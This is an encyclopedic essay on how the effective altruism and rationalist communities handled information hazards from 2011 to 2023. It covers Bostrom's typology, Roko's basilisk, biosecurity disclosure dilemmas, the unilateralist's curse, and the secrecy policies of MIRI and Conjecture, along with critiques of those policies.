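# Information hazards and secrecy norms in effective altruism and rationalism, 2011–2023

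## Bostrom's typology of harmful knowledge and its spread through the forums

An information hazard is a risk that comes from spreading true information. The philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the term, and between 2011 and 2023 members of two overlapping communities, effective altruism and rationalism, developed habits of discretion and secrecy around it. Effective altruists use evidence and argument to work out how to do the most good with their money and time. Many have concluded that they should reduce existential risk, the risk of human extinction or another permanent ruin of humanity's prospects. Rationalists use probability theory and the psychology of bias to try to reason better. Their main forum is LessWrong, which the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky founded in 2009.

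Both communities worry about artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine that could reason about any subject people can, perhaps far better. Alignment research is work on making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. Capabilities are what AI systems can do, and a capabilities insight is an idea that makes them more powerful or cheaper to train. Much of the later secrecy about AI came from the fear that an alignment discovery might also be a capabilities insight.

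In July 2010, before Bostrom's paper reached a journal, a LessWrong user called Roko argued that a future superintelligence, however benevolent, might punish people who had known about existential risk and had not given all they could to reduce it. Anyone who had thought about the argument would be a likelier target, so reading it was supposedly dangerous. Roko meant this as a reason never to build such a machine. Yudkowsky rebuked Roko in capital letters, deleted the post and its comments, and banned the topic for several years. The quarrel became notorious as "Roko's basilisk". The name comes from the mythical reptile whose glance kills, by way of a 1988 story by David Langford.

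Most commenters rejected the argument, reasoning that a machine that already exists gains nothing by punishing anyone for past choices. Yudkowsky later wrote on Reddit that he had never believed Roko's version either. He feared that somebody might repair it, and he saw no benefit to readers that would offset even a small chance of harm. The ban failed badly at containing the idea. According to *Roko's basilisk*, a wiki article on the Alignment Forum, LessWrong's sister site for alignment researchers, outside websites took up the story because it was taboo. LessWrong's users could not discuss it on their own site, so they did little to correct the claim that they believed it.

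### Bostrom's catalogue

The forums took their definition of an information hazard from Bostrom's *Information Hazards* (2011), which he wrote at Oxford University. *Information Hazards* defines the term as a risk arising from the actual or potential spread of true information that "may cause harm or enable some agent to cause harm". The definition excludes lies and errors. The harm need not outweigh the good, and the person harmed need not deserve protection. A criminal, for example, faces an information hazard when the police might learn his whereabouts.

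Bostrom first sorts hazards into six types by how the information is conveyed. A data hazard comes from specific data, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen or the blueprint of a thermonuclear weapon. An idea hazard comes from a general idea, even without the details needed to carry it out. For example, the idea that a fission reaction could power a bomb may be enough to guide a capable developer, and a demonstration that the bomb works shows rivals that the effort is worthwhile.

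Attention hazard is the least obvious of these, because it can arise from facts that are already public. Somebody who wants to do damage has many options and must search among them. If defenders talk constantly about viral weapons, they show that person where to look, and the better they identify their own worst weaknesses, the more their conclusions help an attacker. Suppression can also draw attention to an idea, because an adversary who notices the attempt to hide it may infer that it is valuable. Bostrom gives the example of *Spycatcher*, a dull memoir that became a bestseller after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it. He had made both points in a 2009 draft, a year before Yudkowsky provided an example on LessWrong.

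The other three modes come up less often in the later debates. A template hazard arises when people copy a model, such as a bad role model or a rival's way of organising a firm. A signaling hazard comes from what an act reveals about the person who does it. For example, able academics may avoid an important subject because it also attracts cranks. An evocation hazard comes from how something is presented, as when a vivid description triggers a state of mind that dry prose would not.

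Bostrom's second classification sorts information hazards by their effects, which range from nuclear war to spoiled film endings. The discussion below relies mostly on three of its entries.

Enemy hazard, a familiar type, arises when an enemy or potential enemy learns something and grows stronger. Bostrom argues that if a country is far ahead in weapons, and its secrets leak faster as its lead widens, more research adds little to its safety. The research mainly speeds both sides towards more destructive weapons, so the leader may do better to advance at the slowest pace that preserves an acceptable margin.

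A development hazard arises when progress in a field gives people new technological, organisational or economic powers, some of which do damage whoever holds them, even without an enemy. Many physicists entered the field for the joy of discovery, and their basic work on quantum and particle physics laid the foundations for the bombs that killed perhaps 200,000 people at Hiroshima and Nagasaki. Bostrom thinks the early physicists had some excuse for not foreseeing this, and that scientists who know the history have much less. He names biotechnology, molecular nanotechnology and AI as fields where something similar could happen. He also includes farming and medical advances that reduce infant mortality, because they might lead to overpopulation, but adds that an advance with this kind of hazard is not necessarily bad on balance.

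Norm hazard arises where people behave well because they expect others to do so. Honesty benefits people in a country with little corruption but leaves them open to exploitation in a very corrupt one. True information about how others behave can move a society from the better state to the worse one.

Under the same heading, Bostrom shows how extra information can make a crowd worse at finding its way. Rock fans driving to the Glastonbury festival reach a junction where vandals have spoiled the signs. Each driver vaguely remembers the route, with a two in three chance of being right. The first two cars turn right. The third driver remembers left but trusts the two cars more and follows them, as does everyone behind. The chance that the first two drivers were both wrong is 1/3 × 1/3, or 1/9, and in that case the whole crowd is lost. In thick fog, where nobody can see the car in front, each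 driver would rely on memory and about two thirds would arrive.

### What Bostrom left open

Bostrom makes little case for secrecy in the paper. He declines at the outset to estimate how common or serious these harms are, or how they compare with the benefits of information, and near the end he says that policy is beyond the paper's scope. In many cases, he writes, "the best response is no response". He also says that knowledge may be so valuable that society spends too little on finding and spreading it, even when every hazard is counted.

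Bostrom lists measures milder than censorship or secrecy for hazards that do call for action. People can put less effort into making certain discoveries, provide more information when the danger comes from incomplete knowledge, or take care over the format and context in which they present information. He warns that restrictions on information have often served special interests, and quotes the physicist Arthur Kantrowitz on insiders who gain status and power from access to secrets.

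Bostrom closes with two opposed responses to information hazards. Scholars might give up their unconditional loyalty to truth and ask which fields to support, which to leave alone, and which to actively impede. Because scholars are biased in favour of their own subjects, outsiders would have to share in those decisions. Alternatively, scholars might hold to free inquiry, arguing that its record is very good and that attempts to steer it are dangerous. Bostrom says it is hard to tell which response has more to recommend it.

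Bostrom does, however, give defenders of openness an argument from his own typology. He writes that perhaps the strongest reason for an uncompromising commitment to free speech and inquiry is itself a norm hazard. People report honestly, and believe what others report, partly because they expect others to be honest. When people discover that a respected group has concealed something, even for a good reason, they learn a true fact about how that group behaves. They then trust its next statement a little less and feel a little freer to make exceptions of their own. Together these exceptions can ruin the norm, even if each is defensible on its own.

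Secrecy also creates a hazard, so naming a hazard isn't enough to justify it, and defenders of openness can accept that true information can do harm. The two sides have to compare the sizes of the hazards, but Bostrom doesn't estimate how fragile the norms are. His opening pages give some reason to think they are fairly sturdy. He lists jury rules, anonymous peer review, patient confidentiality and blinded drug trials as cases where society already cultivates ignorance, and truth-seeking has survived all of them. Those exceptions are public and have settled rules, so the argument is stronger against what Bostrom calls "convenient exceptions", which people grant themselves case by case.

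### From a seminar to the forums

Bostrom's *Information Hazards* circulated before its publication in 2011, and the 2009 draft already contains the definition, the six modes and the closing argument about norms. On 14 June 2012 the user Alex_Altair created an entry on the wiki shared by LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, crediting the concept to the 2011 paper and reproducing its table. The edit history of the Alignment Forum's *Information Hazards* (2012) shows that another user, Ruby, cut the entry in April 2020 to a short definition and a warning that excessive controls on information have "perils" of their own. Ruby restored the table that October.

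Owen Cotton-Barratt taught the concept in half of a session at Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford. The session took place on 2 December 2015, according to the Oxford Martin School's listing for the *Future of Humanity Institute seminar series, 'Big Picture Thinking'* (2015). His handout, *Differential progress and information hazards*, names the 2011 paper as the major reference. He reduced the paper's long catalogue to four types that bear on existential risk: technologies that arrive in a dangerous order, changes that make norms less stable, tools for hostile actors, and shifts of attention in unhelpful directions. As an example of the last, he suggested that discussing a risk too early might make people defensive. He listed as an open question how an institute that studies existential risk should itself treat information hazards.

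For some years, few people on LessWrong wrote about information hazards. The site's *Information Hazards* tag includes only three posts from 2011 to 2017, compared with thirteen from 2020 and another thirteen from 2022. Users apply tags by hand, so the count is rough, but the rise is too steep to be caused by inconsistent tagging. Six of the 2020 posts date from February. In one of them, *What are information hazards*, which also appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum, MichaelA (2020) restated Bostrom's types and concluded that it will sometimes be best not to create or spread even true information, a conclusion Bostrom had held back from drawing.

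Within weeks, a user asked Ben Pace, an administrator of LessWrong, to delete a post because they considered it an information hazard. The post criticised how the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the American public health agency, was handling the coronavirus. Pace refused and published his reasons in *Thoughts on the Scope of LessWrong's Infohazard Policies* (2020).

Pace began by arguing that calling something an infohazard means only that it can do damage, and that people often rightly accept such damage. For example, he sometimes put his home address on public event pages, which helped friends find him but could also help burglars. He then named two kinds of information that he believed people working on existential risks from biology agreed to suppress: even rough designs for pathogens that could kill millions, and weaknesses that an adversary could currently exploit.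 If someone had posted a pathogen design, Pace would have moved the post back to the author's drafts and talked to the author, and he was prepared to remove it permanently.

By contrast, Pace thought the CDC post could do severe but not existential harm. He could imagine it spreading widely, eroding trust in the agency and leading some people to break a later quarantine and die. He weighed this against the value of telling readers how far to rely on official advice, the chance to reform the agency while the crisis had people's attention, and the protection of open discussion. He finished by quoting Bostrom's passage on norm hazard in full.

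Pace's post is the best evidence of the paper's influence on moderation, because he used the paper to make a decision. He did not follow it closely, however. He counted an argument with a false conclusion as an infohazard, although Bostrom's definition covers only true information. He described the paper as ending with a call for free speech, but Bostrom sets out two responses and leaves the choice open. Pace's decision rested mainly on the view that the case for open discussion gives way when existential risk is at stake. He attributed this view to Bostrom, but the 2011 paper contains no such threshold.

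It was also hard to apply. Pace first said he would remove guides to escaping quarantine, then added a note that he was no longer confident about this, since people who break quarantine often do so because they distrust the government. One critic replied that the original complaint had been about the post's quality, saying it contained factual errors and went beyond criticizing the CDC by urging uninformed readers to ignore it.

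There is less evidence of influence elsewhere. In 2018, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an alignment nonprofit that Yudkowsky co-founded, adopted a rule of keeping most results internal. MIRI's *2018 update our new research directions* (2018) defends the rule at length without citing the 2011 paper or using the term "information hazard". It mentions only one work by Bostrom, his book *Superintelligence*, as an example of how fast a clear concept can spread. The AI company Conjecture called its July 2022 policy the "Internal Infohazard Policy", but the word "infohazard" was already common on LessWrong by then, so the title is little evidence of where the policy came from.

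### One word for two dangers

By 2022 people commonly used "infohazard" in two senses. Bostrom's definition covers both information that harms the person who learns it, such as a film spoiler, and information that may harm everyone else, such as a pathogen genome. The basilisk affair had led many people to associate the word with the first sense, while those who worked on biological weapons or AI mostly meant the second.

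Yudkowsky (2022), in *Don't use 'infohazard' for collectively destructive info*, asked for separate words for two kinds of information. He wanted to keep "infohazard" for information that a person would rather not hear, and would even pay a little to avoid. His example of the other kind was a cheap way to make nuclear weapons from household materials. An individual might gain by using or selling the recipe, but society would much prefer that nobody knew it. He worried that "infohazard" would carry "strange and mystical connotations" from the first kind into the second, which is an ordinary conflict between private gain and public harm. After considering "sociohazard" and a commenter's "outfohazard", he settled on "exfohazard".

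The difference matters because it determines who needs persuading. A spoiler warning works because writer and reader want the same thing. Someone denied a weapon recipe may have good reason to want it, and whoever withholds it overrides that wish to protect others. Calling the recipe an infohazard in the narrow sense would wrongly imply that it is withheld for the reader's own good.

"Exfohazard" caught on only in part. Conjecture's policy, published two weeks after Yudkowsky's post, still used "infohazard". In a later review of the post, a writer who had earlier proposed "cognitohazard" for information that harms its hearer reported that this had not caught on either, and that people in biodefence still used "infohazard" in Bostrom's broad sense. Another reviewer used "exfohazard" a lot. The word took hold mainly in discussions of AI, where its meaning drifted. *Publishing alignment research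 and exfohazards* defines it as "information that should not be leaked". Under that definition, calling something an exfohazard means having already decided against releasing it, whereas Bostrom had defined a risk, to be weighed against benefits and often ignored.

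## Discretion in biosecurity and its costs

Effective altruists' strongest case for discretion was in biology. With the right knowledge, a small group might be able to cause an engineered pandemic, which could kill people everywhere, and nobody can take back a published result. Lewis, Millett and colleagues, most of whom worked at Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute, argued in *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (2018) that information was overtaking physical samples of germs and toxins as the field's main security concern.

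The danger of a finding depends partly on who could use it. Only something like a state can build a nuclear weapon, even with perfect knowledge of how to do it, whereas a single person could exploit a flaw in a bank's software. Biological findings vary in how much money, equipment and practical skill it takes to misuse them. Publishing an easily discovered result does little harm if the likely attackers are few and sophisticated, because they probably know it already, but if they are many and unskilled, it may help them past an obstacle they couldn't have overcome alone.

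### Three decisions about disclosure

One of the three cases Lewis and colleagues examined was a 2001 paper on a modified mousepox virus that killed vaccinated mice. The Australian researchers who published it had been looking for a way to control mouse populations. Smallpox is a related virus, and critics feared that someone could defeat the smallpox vaccine in a similar way. The Australian government judged publication safer, largely because another group might otherwise repeat the work without realising what it could produce. Some experts later thought the paper was useful because it showed that a vaccine alone would not be enough and prompted work on smallpox drugs.

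In 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier and Yoshihiro Kawaoka, found that H5N1 bird flu could become transmissible between mammals. An advisory board to the US government recommended against publishing their papers. Researchers paused such work while governments and the World Health Organization debated it. Both papers appeared in 2012, and officials later introduced rules for vetting such projects before funding them. Opponents still thought the published sequences would help an attacker. Supporters replied that health agencies needed to know which mutations to watch for in a virus that had killed 454 of the 860 people with confirmed infections since 2003.

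In the third case, researchers did withhold information. In 2013 they reported a new type of botulinum toxin that existing antitoxins did not neutralise. They asked to publish without its genetic sequence, and the journal agreed because there was no known antitoxin. The decision also limited the number of laboratories that could work on a treatment or check the claim, which helped delay the discovery that the threat was exaggerated. When other laboratories eventually received the strain, their results contradicted the original findings on both the sequence and the antitoxins.

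These cases can't show how often discretion works, because findings that researchers keep quiet rarely become case studies. Lewis and colleagues mention stories of scientists who destroyed their virus stocks after an alarming result and never published.

Their first recommendation is to predict, before work begins, which projects will produce hazardous information. A finding is more worrying if it adds a lot to what is already public, supplies the hardest missing piece of a dangerous project, or makes up for another resource an attacker lacks. They also advise caution when the danger is uncertain, since underestimating it usually does more harm than overestimating it.

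They next ask researchers to work out how much the information would help good and bad actors. They lean towards at least limited disclosure of the botulinum sequence, because the worst plausible outcome was a new terror weapon rather than a global catastrophe. They would require a stronger case for disclosing the mousepox research, because vaccine-resistant smallpox could threaten civilisation.

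Finally, they recommend disclosing information in whatever way most disadvantages bad actors. That can mean publishing in full, checking who gets access, or not pointing out a possible misuse. Timing also matters, because a public dispute over a paper that is already circulating creates an attention hazard.

### The unilateralist's curse

Even if most scientists weigh the risks and benefits of disclosure well, one who doesn't can make the information public. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg named this problem and gave a simple model of it in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016), which they had circulated as a working paper in 2013.

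Suppose N well-meaning groups hold the same dangerous finding, and each will publish it if it thinks that would do more good than harm. If publication would in fact do more harm than good, and each group independently has a probability p of misjudging this, the chance that at least one publishes is 1 − (1 − p)^N. With ten groups and a 10% chance of error each, that chance is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65%.

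That figure assumes the groups make their errors independently. Scientists who trained together, read the same papers and consult the same advisers will often make the same mistake. If their errors were identical, ten groups would be no more likely to publish than one, and the chance would be 10%. But if a shared wish for publications and patents raised each group's chance of error to 20%, at least one of ten otherwise independent groups would publish about 89% of the time, and a vote among the groups wouldn't correct the bias they share.

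Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", under which people in this position make themselves less likely to act alone. They can pool their evidence, demand a larger apparent benefit before acting, or follow a majority vote, imagining the result if they can't hold one. Pooling evidence is awkward when sharing it is hazardous. The curse also applies in reverse when any one person can block a project, because the most pessimistic person then decides and good projects fail too often.

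Bostrom and colleagues concede that history may not support their principle of conformity, since many advances came from people who defied their peers. A forum post, *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, builds on this concession. Bostrom and colleagues' own response is that past scholars may have been so deferential that the unilateralist's curse partly corrected for it, and that modern science needs less correction because it rewards independence. By the same reasoning, conformity would harm any community that already defers too much.

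Gregory Lewis soon applied the idea to horsepox, an extinct relative of smallpox that a Canadian laboratory had synthesised. In *Horsepox synthesis*, Lewis (2018) asked whether this was a case of one scientist in a hundred pursuing work that the rest would have left alone. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2018), two leading journals rejected the paper before PLOS One published it in January 2018. In *Reducing global catastrophic biological risks*, a 2020 guide from the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, Lewis made the general point that a scientist whom one journal turns down on safety grounds can try another. The two journals may have rejected the horsepox paper for other reasons.

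Horsepox fits the model imperfectly, because commercial and career motives may have mattered as well as honest error. The curse also applies only if publication was a mistake. *Biosecurity Implications for the Synthesis of Horsepox, an Orthopoxvirus*, by DiEuliis, Berger and Gronvall, gave some reason to doubt that it was, concluding that such work would remain technically difficult after publication, which would limit who could misuse it. Gigi Gronvall was also one of Lewis's co-authors on information hazards, so even people who took those hazards seriously disagreed about horsepox.

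The biologist Kevin Esvelt was more worried by the publicity. In *Inoculating science against potential pandemics and information hazards* (2018), he pointed out that specialists already knew such a synthesis was possible, but news reports then explained the implications to everyone else. He deliberately left out citations when he mentioned dangerous material that was already online, and urged authors, editors and journalists to use similar caution. He also criticized the secrecy of scientists who hide their plans for fear that rivals will beat them to a result, because it prevents others from suggesting a safer experiment in time. He wanted experts to review the riskiest plans confidentially before work began.

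### Unwritten rules

Within effective altruism, discretion depended mostly on personal judgement and private advice. In the 80,000 Hours guide, Lewis put discretion first among the traits suited to work on catastrophic biological risks. He advised newcomers not to decide alone what to disclose, and thought the community's consensus would usually be better than the judgement of amateurs outside it. He thought some research, such as working out the most dangerous changes one could make to a pathogen, was probably better not done at all. According to the same guide, one foundation, Open Philanthropy, made the great bulk of grants aimed explicitly at these risks. A newcomer who followed Lewis's advice would therefore depend on a small circle of people, many of them with the same funder.

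In a forum post written shortly before the COVID-19 pandemic, Crawford, Adamson and Ladish complained that people said "info hazard" to end discussions, even of public information, and then could not explain why without creating another hazard. They tried to replace this habit with a list of the risks of sharing information and of withholding it.

Four of the risks they list from sharing information come from combining two distinctions. The information may be a new idea or the practical details of carrying one out, and the person who receives it may be malicious or merely careless. Well-meaning people can also do serious damage. In 1997, a rabbit disease began to spread in New Zealand after the government had refused to approve its release, and the authorities believed that farmers had smuggled it in to control pests. Information that is harmless today may also become dangerous as technology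 improves, as the smallpox genome did once DNA synthesis became cheap. The last risk is that people who first hear a good idea presented poorly will dismiss it when they later hear it presented well.

Their risks from secrecy are less familiar:

- Researchers lose progress, because they can't build defences against threats they haven't heard of.
- Dangerous work continues because nobody outside the laboratory knows to object. In the early 1970s a student's casual remark about a planned experiment led another scientist to raise dangers that her laboratory had not thought through.
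- People who each see only part of a project may not realise that they are helping to make something harmful.
- Talented people and funders stay away from a field that looks empty.
- Suppression can backfire, as it did with Roko's basilisk.

Crawford and colleagues give no weights or probabilities, so two careful people could use their list and reach opposite decisions. But anyone who uses the list to argue for silence must at least consider the harm silence would do.

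Lewis replied in the comments that hazardous information was often, perhaps usually, not the main reason for discretion. Biosecurity was a mature field with powerful interests and delicate politics, and clumsy newcomers could alienate the officials and scientists whose support any proposal needed. He offered a second opinion to anyone unsure what to share. If Lewis was right, outsiders who were told "infohazard" were often given the wrong reason for the secrecy, and defining the term better would not have made much more of the discussion public.

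### Montazeri's critique

In a 2023 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Nadia Montazeri described the problems these habits caused. She argued that even senior people had no agreed threshold for what counted as an infohazard. Junior people could not easily learn the rules from them, because correcting a mistake might mean discussing the dangerous information. She wrote that Open Philanthropy was in effect the gatekeeper for all community-building in the field. Its staff were unusually cautious and had too little time to explain their reasoning to people individually, so junior people deferred to conclusions they could not check. Junior people also struggled to compare biological risks with risks from AI, because seriously estimating whether a pandemic could cause extinction requires the details that people avoid discussing.

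Some of her most striking evidence comes from anonymous sources. A biosecurity researcher told her that some junior people fixated on a "gospel" of a few approved interventions, mainly protective equipment and germ-killing ultraviolet light. A mentor said that policy advocates could not fully disclose the reasons for their proposals, and that this was already causing a backlash against effective altruists in biosecurity. Another person described a sympathetic professor who could not see how the community expected to solve a problem it would not discuss. These accounts are plausible, and sources who depend on a single funder have good reason to stay anonymous, but the accounts don't show how common the problems were.

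Her example of protective equipment is easier to check. Powered respirators for 1% of the world's population, or 80 million people, would cost $40 billion at $500 each, before storage and management. They last about five years, so maintaining the stockpile would cost roughly $8 billion a year. To justify that expense, advocates would have to show that a pathogen could do irreparable damage and that ordinary masks would not be enough. Both arguments depend on details they are reluctant to publish. Lewis had pointed out in the 80,000 Hours guide that many measures against catastrophic pandemics also help against ordinary outbreaks. Advocates can make that argument openly, but it would hardly justify a purchase of this size.

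Montazeri proposed a manual with clearer guidance on what is hazardous, a hotline to a trusted person, and a secure forum with controlled membership. The manual would do most to reduce deference, because people could read and criticise its rules. The hotline would give quicker answers but leave the decision to the person who answered. Funders did have a written checklist for screening grants for information hazards, in *Global Catastrophic Biological Risks*, a guide for philanthropists.

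The head of biosecurity grantmaking at Effective Giving, a philanthropic organisation, welcomed the critique but thought that infohazards explained only part of the opacity. Other causes there included the time it takes to publish, relationships with prospective donors, and public relations. These seemed easier to fix, and the field could begin by openly debating less sensitive subjects, such as how to maintain the norm against biological weapons. This reply covers only one organisation, but it is consistent with Lewis's earlier comment and comes from someone with little to gain by admitting that there were other causes.

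### RAND's written procedure

*Living Framework and Guidelines for Information Disclosure in Biosecurity* (2025) sets out how the Meselson Center, which studies biological threats at the think tank RAND, decides whether to release its own findings. Before a project gets approval, researchers complete a short form stating what hazardous information it might produce, who could misuse it and what good it could do. They complete a more detailed form within eight weeks of starting, or by the project's midpoint if that comes sooner, and repeat both forms before publication.

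They also score the likelihood and the consequences of misuse from one to five. A grid turns the two scores into a risk group, which guides the decision. For example, a project that scores three for likelihood and two for consequences can go ahead, but the centre would publish its results without the methods or sensitive datasets. In difficult cases the centre's leaders can convene a review board that includes outside experts, though the leaders make the final decision.

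The procedure gives junior researchers at the centre a visible threshold and a record of the reasons for each decision, both of which Montazeri said junior researchers lacked in effective altruism. The scores still depend on judgement. RAND's researchers warn that the grid can put a 0.01% chance and a 1% chance in the same box, even though the expected harm differs a hundredfold, and they ask for special care with unlikely but very severe events. Effective altruists worry most about such events. The procedure also binds only the centre, so another group with the same finding could still publish it.

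## How MIRI and Conjecture kept research private

In November 2018 MIRI adopted a general rule for its AI research, whereas biologists who worried about information hazards mostly decided about one finding at a time. Nate Soares (2018), MIRI's executive director, called the approach "nondisclosed-by-default". Most results would stay inside MIRI unless somebody explicitly decided to release them, usually because they expected a specific benefit to safety.

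Much of this research was part of a programme MIRI began in 2017. Most modern AI is trained by gradient descent, which adjusts a network's numbers little by little to reduce its errors, and the resulting systems are hard to understand. MIRI wanted a new foundation for AI that would be transparent from the start and easier to align. It also wanted to clear up confusion about basic concepts such as "optimization", an aim Soares called "deconfusion".

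### Soares's reasons

Soares also had reasons for secrecy other than danger. MIRI was in a hurry, and explaining its work to outsiders took time. He also doubted that outsiders would gain much from half-formed ideas. He compared MIRI's work to the notebooks of Michael Faraday, who discovered many electromagnetic phenomena by intuition but couldn't state them formally. James Clerk Maxwell later condensed hundreds of pages of Faraday's notes into a few equations, and most scientists could wait for those. The comparison also supports openness, because Maxwell had to read Faraday's work before he could condense it. Under MIRI's rule, anyone who did the same for its research would probably have to be on its staff.

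Soares explained the danger by contrasting two pieces of mathematics. Ordinary computer arithmetic gives a single number, which may contain a rounding error, while interval arithmetic gives a lower and an upper bound. If a number lies between 3.9 and 4.1, interval arithmetic puts its square root between about 1.97 and 2.03. The user learns how large the error could be, but the calculation runs no faster. If alignment insights are like this, MIRI should spread them as widely as possible.

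Probability and statistics were central to the discovery of machine learning, and researchers still use them to understand their algorithms. Yet nobody can sort pictures of cats with probability theory alone, and an engineer can build an image classifier without thinking much about probability. An alignment insight with similarly indirect uses could make AI more powerful in ways its discoverers never considered.

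Soares thought nobody could tell early on which kind of insight they had, because the ideas that follow from it might take five or ten years to appear. He therefore favoured delaying publication, possibly for a very long time. In 2023 he urged similar caution about some interpretability research, which studies how a neural network produces its outputs. He accepted that the danger would be smaller if existing methods were already close to AGI, because MIRI's theories would have little time to influence capabilities. But MIRI's staff disagreed about how close AGI was, and he didn't want a policy that was safe only if AGI arrived soon.

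This argument shows that harm is possible, but Soares didn't estimate how likely it was. MIRI's record gave some reason to think the risk was low. Its researchers had anxiously checked whether it was safe to publish logical induction, a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements. Soares pointed out that machine learning researchers weren't using it by 2018, though by his own reckoning that was too soon to be sure.

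He also argued that secrecy would help MIRI's researchers think. Several of them, including Soares, had noticed that they flinched from ideas whose effects on capabilities they hadn't yet considered. MIRI tried closed rooms and retreats, where everyone knew that no idea would be shared outside without a long approval process. Researchers reported that they thought more freely and brainstormed more widely there. Under the new rule, they could discuss an idea with colleagues first and judge its danger only before sharing it outside.

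The evidence for this benefit was the researchers' own reports. Soares didn't compare what they produced in closed and open settings. Privacy may instead have helped because, as he noted, it spares people the considerable effort of imagining how their work will look to others. If that was the main benefit, MIRI could have achieved it by letting researchers work undisturbed and publish later.

### The costs MIRI expected

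Soares conceded that the rule would have substantial costs:

- MIRI would find it harder to attract new researchers and to judge them, because it would have fewer chances to try out collaborations.
- Researchers elsewhere would make slower progress without MIRI's insights.
- MIRI would get less useful criticism from visitors and outside scientists.
- Donors would find it harder to tell whether the work deserved their money.
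- Keeping secrets would take administrative effort and have social costs.

He planned to make up for some of the lost recruitment and wasn't very worried about slowing down other researchers. He expected MIRI to suffer the remaining drawbacks in full, but still predicted that the rule would speed up its research considerably.

In *On MIRI's new research directions*, Bensinger (2018) invited LessWrong's users to discuss the announcement. Ben Pace thought the rule made sense for research but was a very bad strategy for outreach and building the field. TurnTrout, who was planning a dissertation on a related subject, feared spending years reaching insights that MIRI already had. Donald Hobson pointed out that Soares had overlooked newcomers. Someone who might join MIRI in five years would prepare by reading its work, and would now have less to read.

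### How the private research turned out

A year later, MIRI described its progress as steady but was disappointed with the concrete results. MIRI's *December 2020 Newsletter* (2020) announced that it was scaling the work back. Bourgon (2020), in *2020 Updates and Strategy*, quoted Soares's judgement that the project had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main focus. Soares didn't know whether to blame MIRI's execution, the difficulty of the subject or the underlying theory. Some staff left, some tried to rescue the project, and others moved on to different experiments.

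Secrecy made the failure less useful to everyone else. Outsiders could not help Soares choose between his three possible explanations because Bourgon gave no technical account of what the team had tried. MIRI did publish other work that year, including new mathematical models of agents, but it came from separate programmes. Still, the failure doesn't show that secrecy was a mistake, since a project this ambitious could easily have failed even if it had been public.

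MIRI may have had little to release. In the comments on *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser*, an employee said that a large research push in 2020 and 2021 was the right bet but produced essentially nothing. The employee may have meant something other than the 2017 programme, since the dates don't quite match.

MIRI kept its main funders at first despite its secrecy. Open Philanthropy gave it $4.38 million in 2020, and MIRI felt secure enough to skip its usual winter fundraiser. Smaller donors were harder to satisfy. In the 2025 discussion, one commenter argued that hiding most of its work might be reasonable when MIRI approached large private donors, but was a poor way to raise money from the public. The commenter suggested that MIRI could at least report what kind of project a dangerous one was and how many hours went into it. The employee replied that MIRI published no complete list of its outputs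 and spending mainly because it wanted the freedom to try unusual projects without justifying each one, not because of infohazards. Outsiders tended to attribute reticence to infohazards when it had other causes, as they did in biosecurity.

By 2024 MIRI had put policy and public communication ahead of research, making its main work the kind of outreach that Soares had set aside in 2018. It doubted that alignment research would succeed in time, but the public and policymakers had taken warnings about AI more seriously than it expected. It now hoped to persuade governments to halt progress towards AI smarter than humans.

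### Two accounts from inside MIRI

MIRI was secretive before it announced the rule. Jessica Taylor, a researcher there from 2015 to 2017, wrote in *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR* (2021) that many of her colleagues had secret projects she learned almost nothing about. (CFAR, the Center for Applied Rationality, runs workshops on reasoning.) Managers told researchers not to ask each other what they were working on, because someone with a secret project might then have to admit it. Instead, researchers were supposed to talk to an executive, who could put people with similar projects in touch.

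Taylor also recalled that someone discouraged her from writing a blog post about when advanced AI would arrive, arguing that a serious discussion among rationalists would make it arrive sooner. She added that these limits made it hard to discuss the limits themselves. In a follow-up, *Occupational Infohazards* (2021), she argued that MIRI's secrecy hid the information people needed to judge whether the secrecy was necessary. She also thought the secrecy had contributed to her severe mental health crisis in 2017. The psychiatrist Scott Alexander disputed her account of the causes, and their exchange left the question unresolved.

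Soares replied that Taylor was truthfully reporting what she remembered, but that she had misunderstood some of their conversations. As he recalled it, researchers had themselves asked to do closed work and then argued at length about what should be kept private, including whether that covered a project's list of participants. He had told them to come to him if they had trouble. Taylor remembered hearing the rule from her superiors at a meeting. She had objected, and thought MIRI might then have changed it. They agree that MIRI considered hiding who was working on what, but disagree about who wanted this and how firm the rule was.

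Another commenter compared MIRI to government and military organisations, where staff routinely keep classified work from close colleagues and sometimes cannot admit that a project exists. Taylor answered that knowing who had a secret project would tell a colleague almost nothing about how to build AI, so the rule against disclosing it protected too little to be worth the isolation. MIRI could have let people say they had a secret project without saying what it was.

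*Thomas Kwa's MIRI research experience* (Bird Concept, Kwa and Raemon, 2023) describes a small MIRI team that Kwa joined in September 2022. Soares mentored the team for about one week in six, and withheld most of his detailed ideas because he thought they were close to capabilities insights. Team members needed his approval to share what he did tell them, but could use their own judgement about their own ideas.

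This was hard to do. The project was meant to absorb Soares's way of thinking, so almost any new idea might owe something to him. Before sharing one, the team would have had to trace which earlier ideas it came from, and Kwa said this discouraged them from sharing anything. When they eventually described their work to an outside researcher, he found so many problems that Kwa would have left sooner if he had heard them earlier. Soares later said that the team's leader, Vivek Hebbar, was supposed to judge what to keep private, rather than Soares himself, but conceded that he might not have made this clear to everyone.

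A comment from the team put the chance that Soares's way of thinking would help capabilities at roughly 15%. If it did, the chance that it would spread to AI companies was 15% if the team was careful and 50% if it talked to many people without publishing. On these guesses, caution reduced the overall risk from 7.5% to about 2%. That reduction could still matter if the harm was enormous, but the team would have had to weigh it against months of work on a weak plan.

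Kwa's account is the clearest evidence that secrecy deprived MIRI of useful criticism, as Soares had predicted. Kwa blamed the team's troubles partly on secrecy, but also on its inexperience, its lack of concrete problems and its difficulty communicating with Soares.

### Conjecture's written rules

Conjecture published a much more detailed procedure, its *Internal Infohazard Policy*, in July 2022. Its chief executive, Connor Leahy, had co-founded EleutherAI, an online collective that trained large language models and released them publicly. Much of EleutherAI's discussion took place on an open chat server, which suited its aim of spreading technology but made dangerous ideas hard to contain. In the policy, the company wrote that alignment required organisations that could coordinate people and use resources in a trustworthy way. This was a major reason for founding Conjecture instead of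 just giving EleutherAI more computing power.

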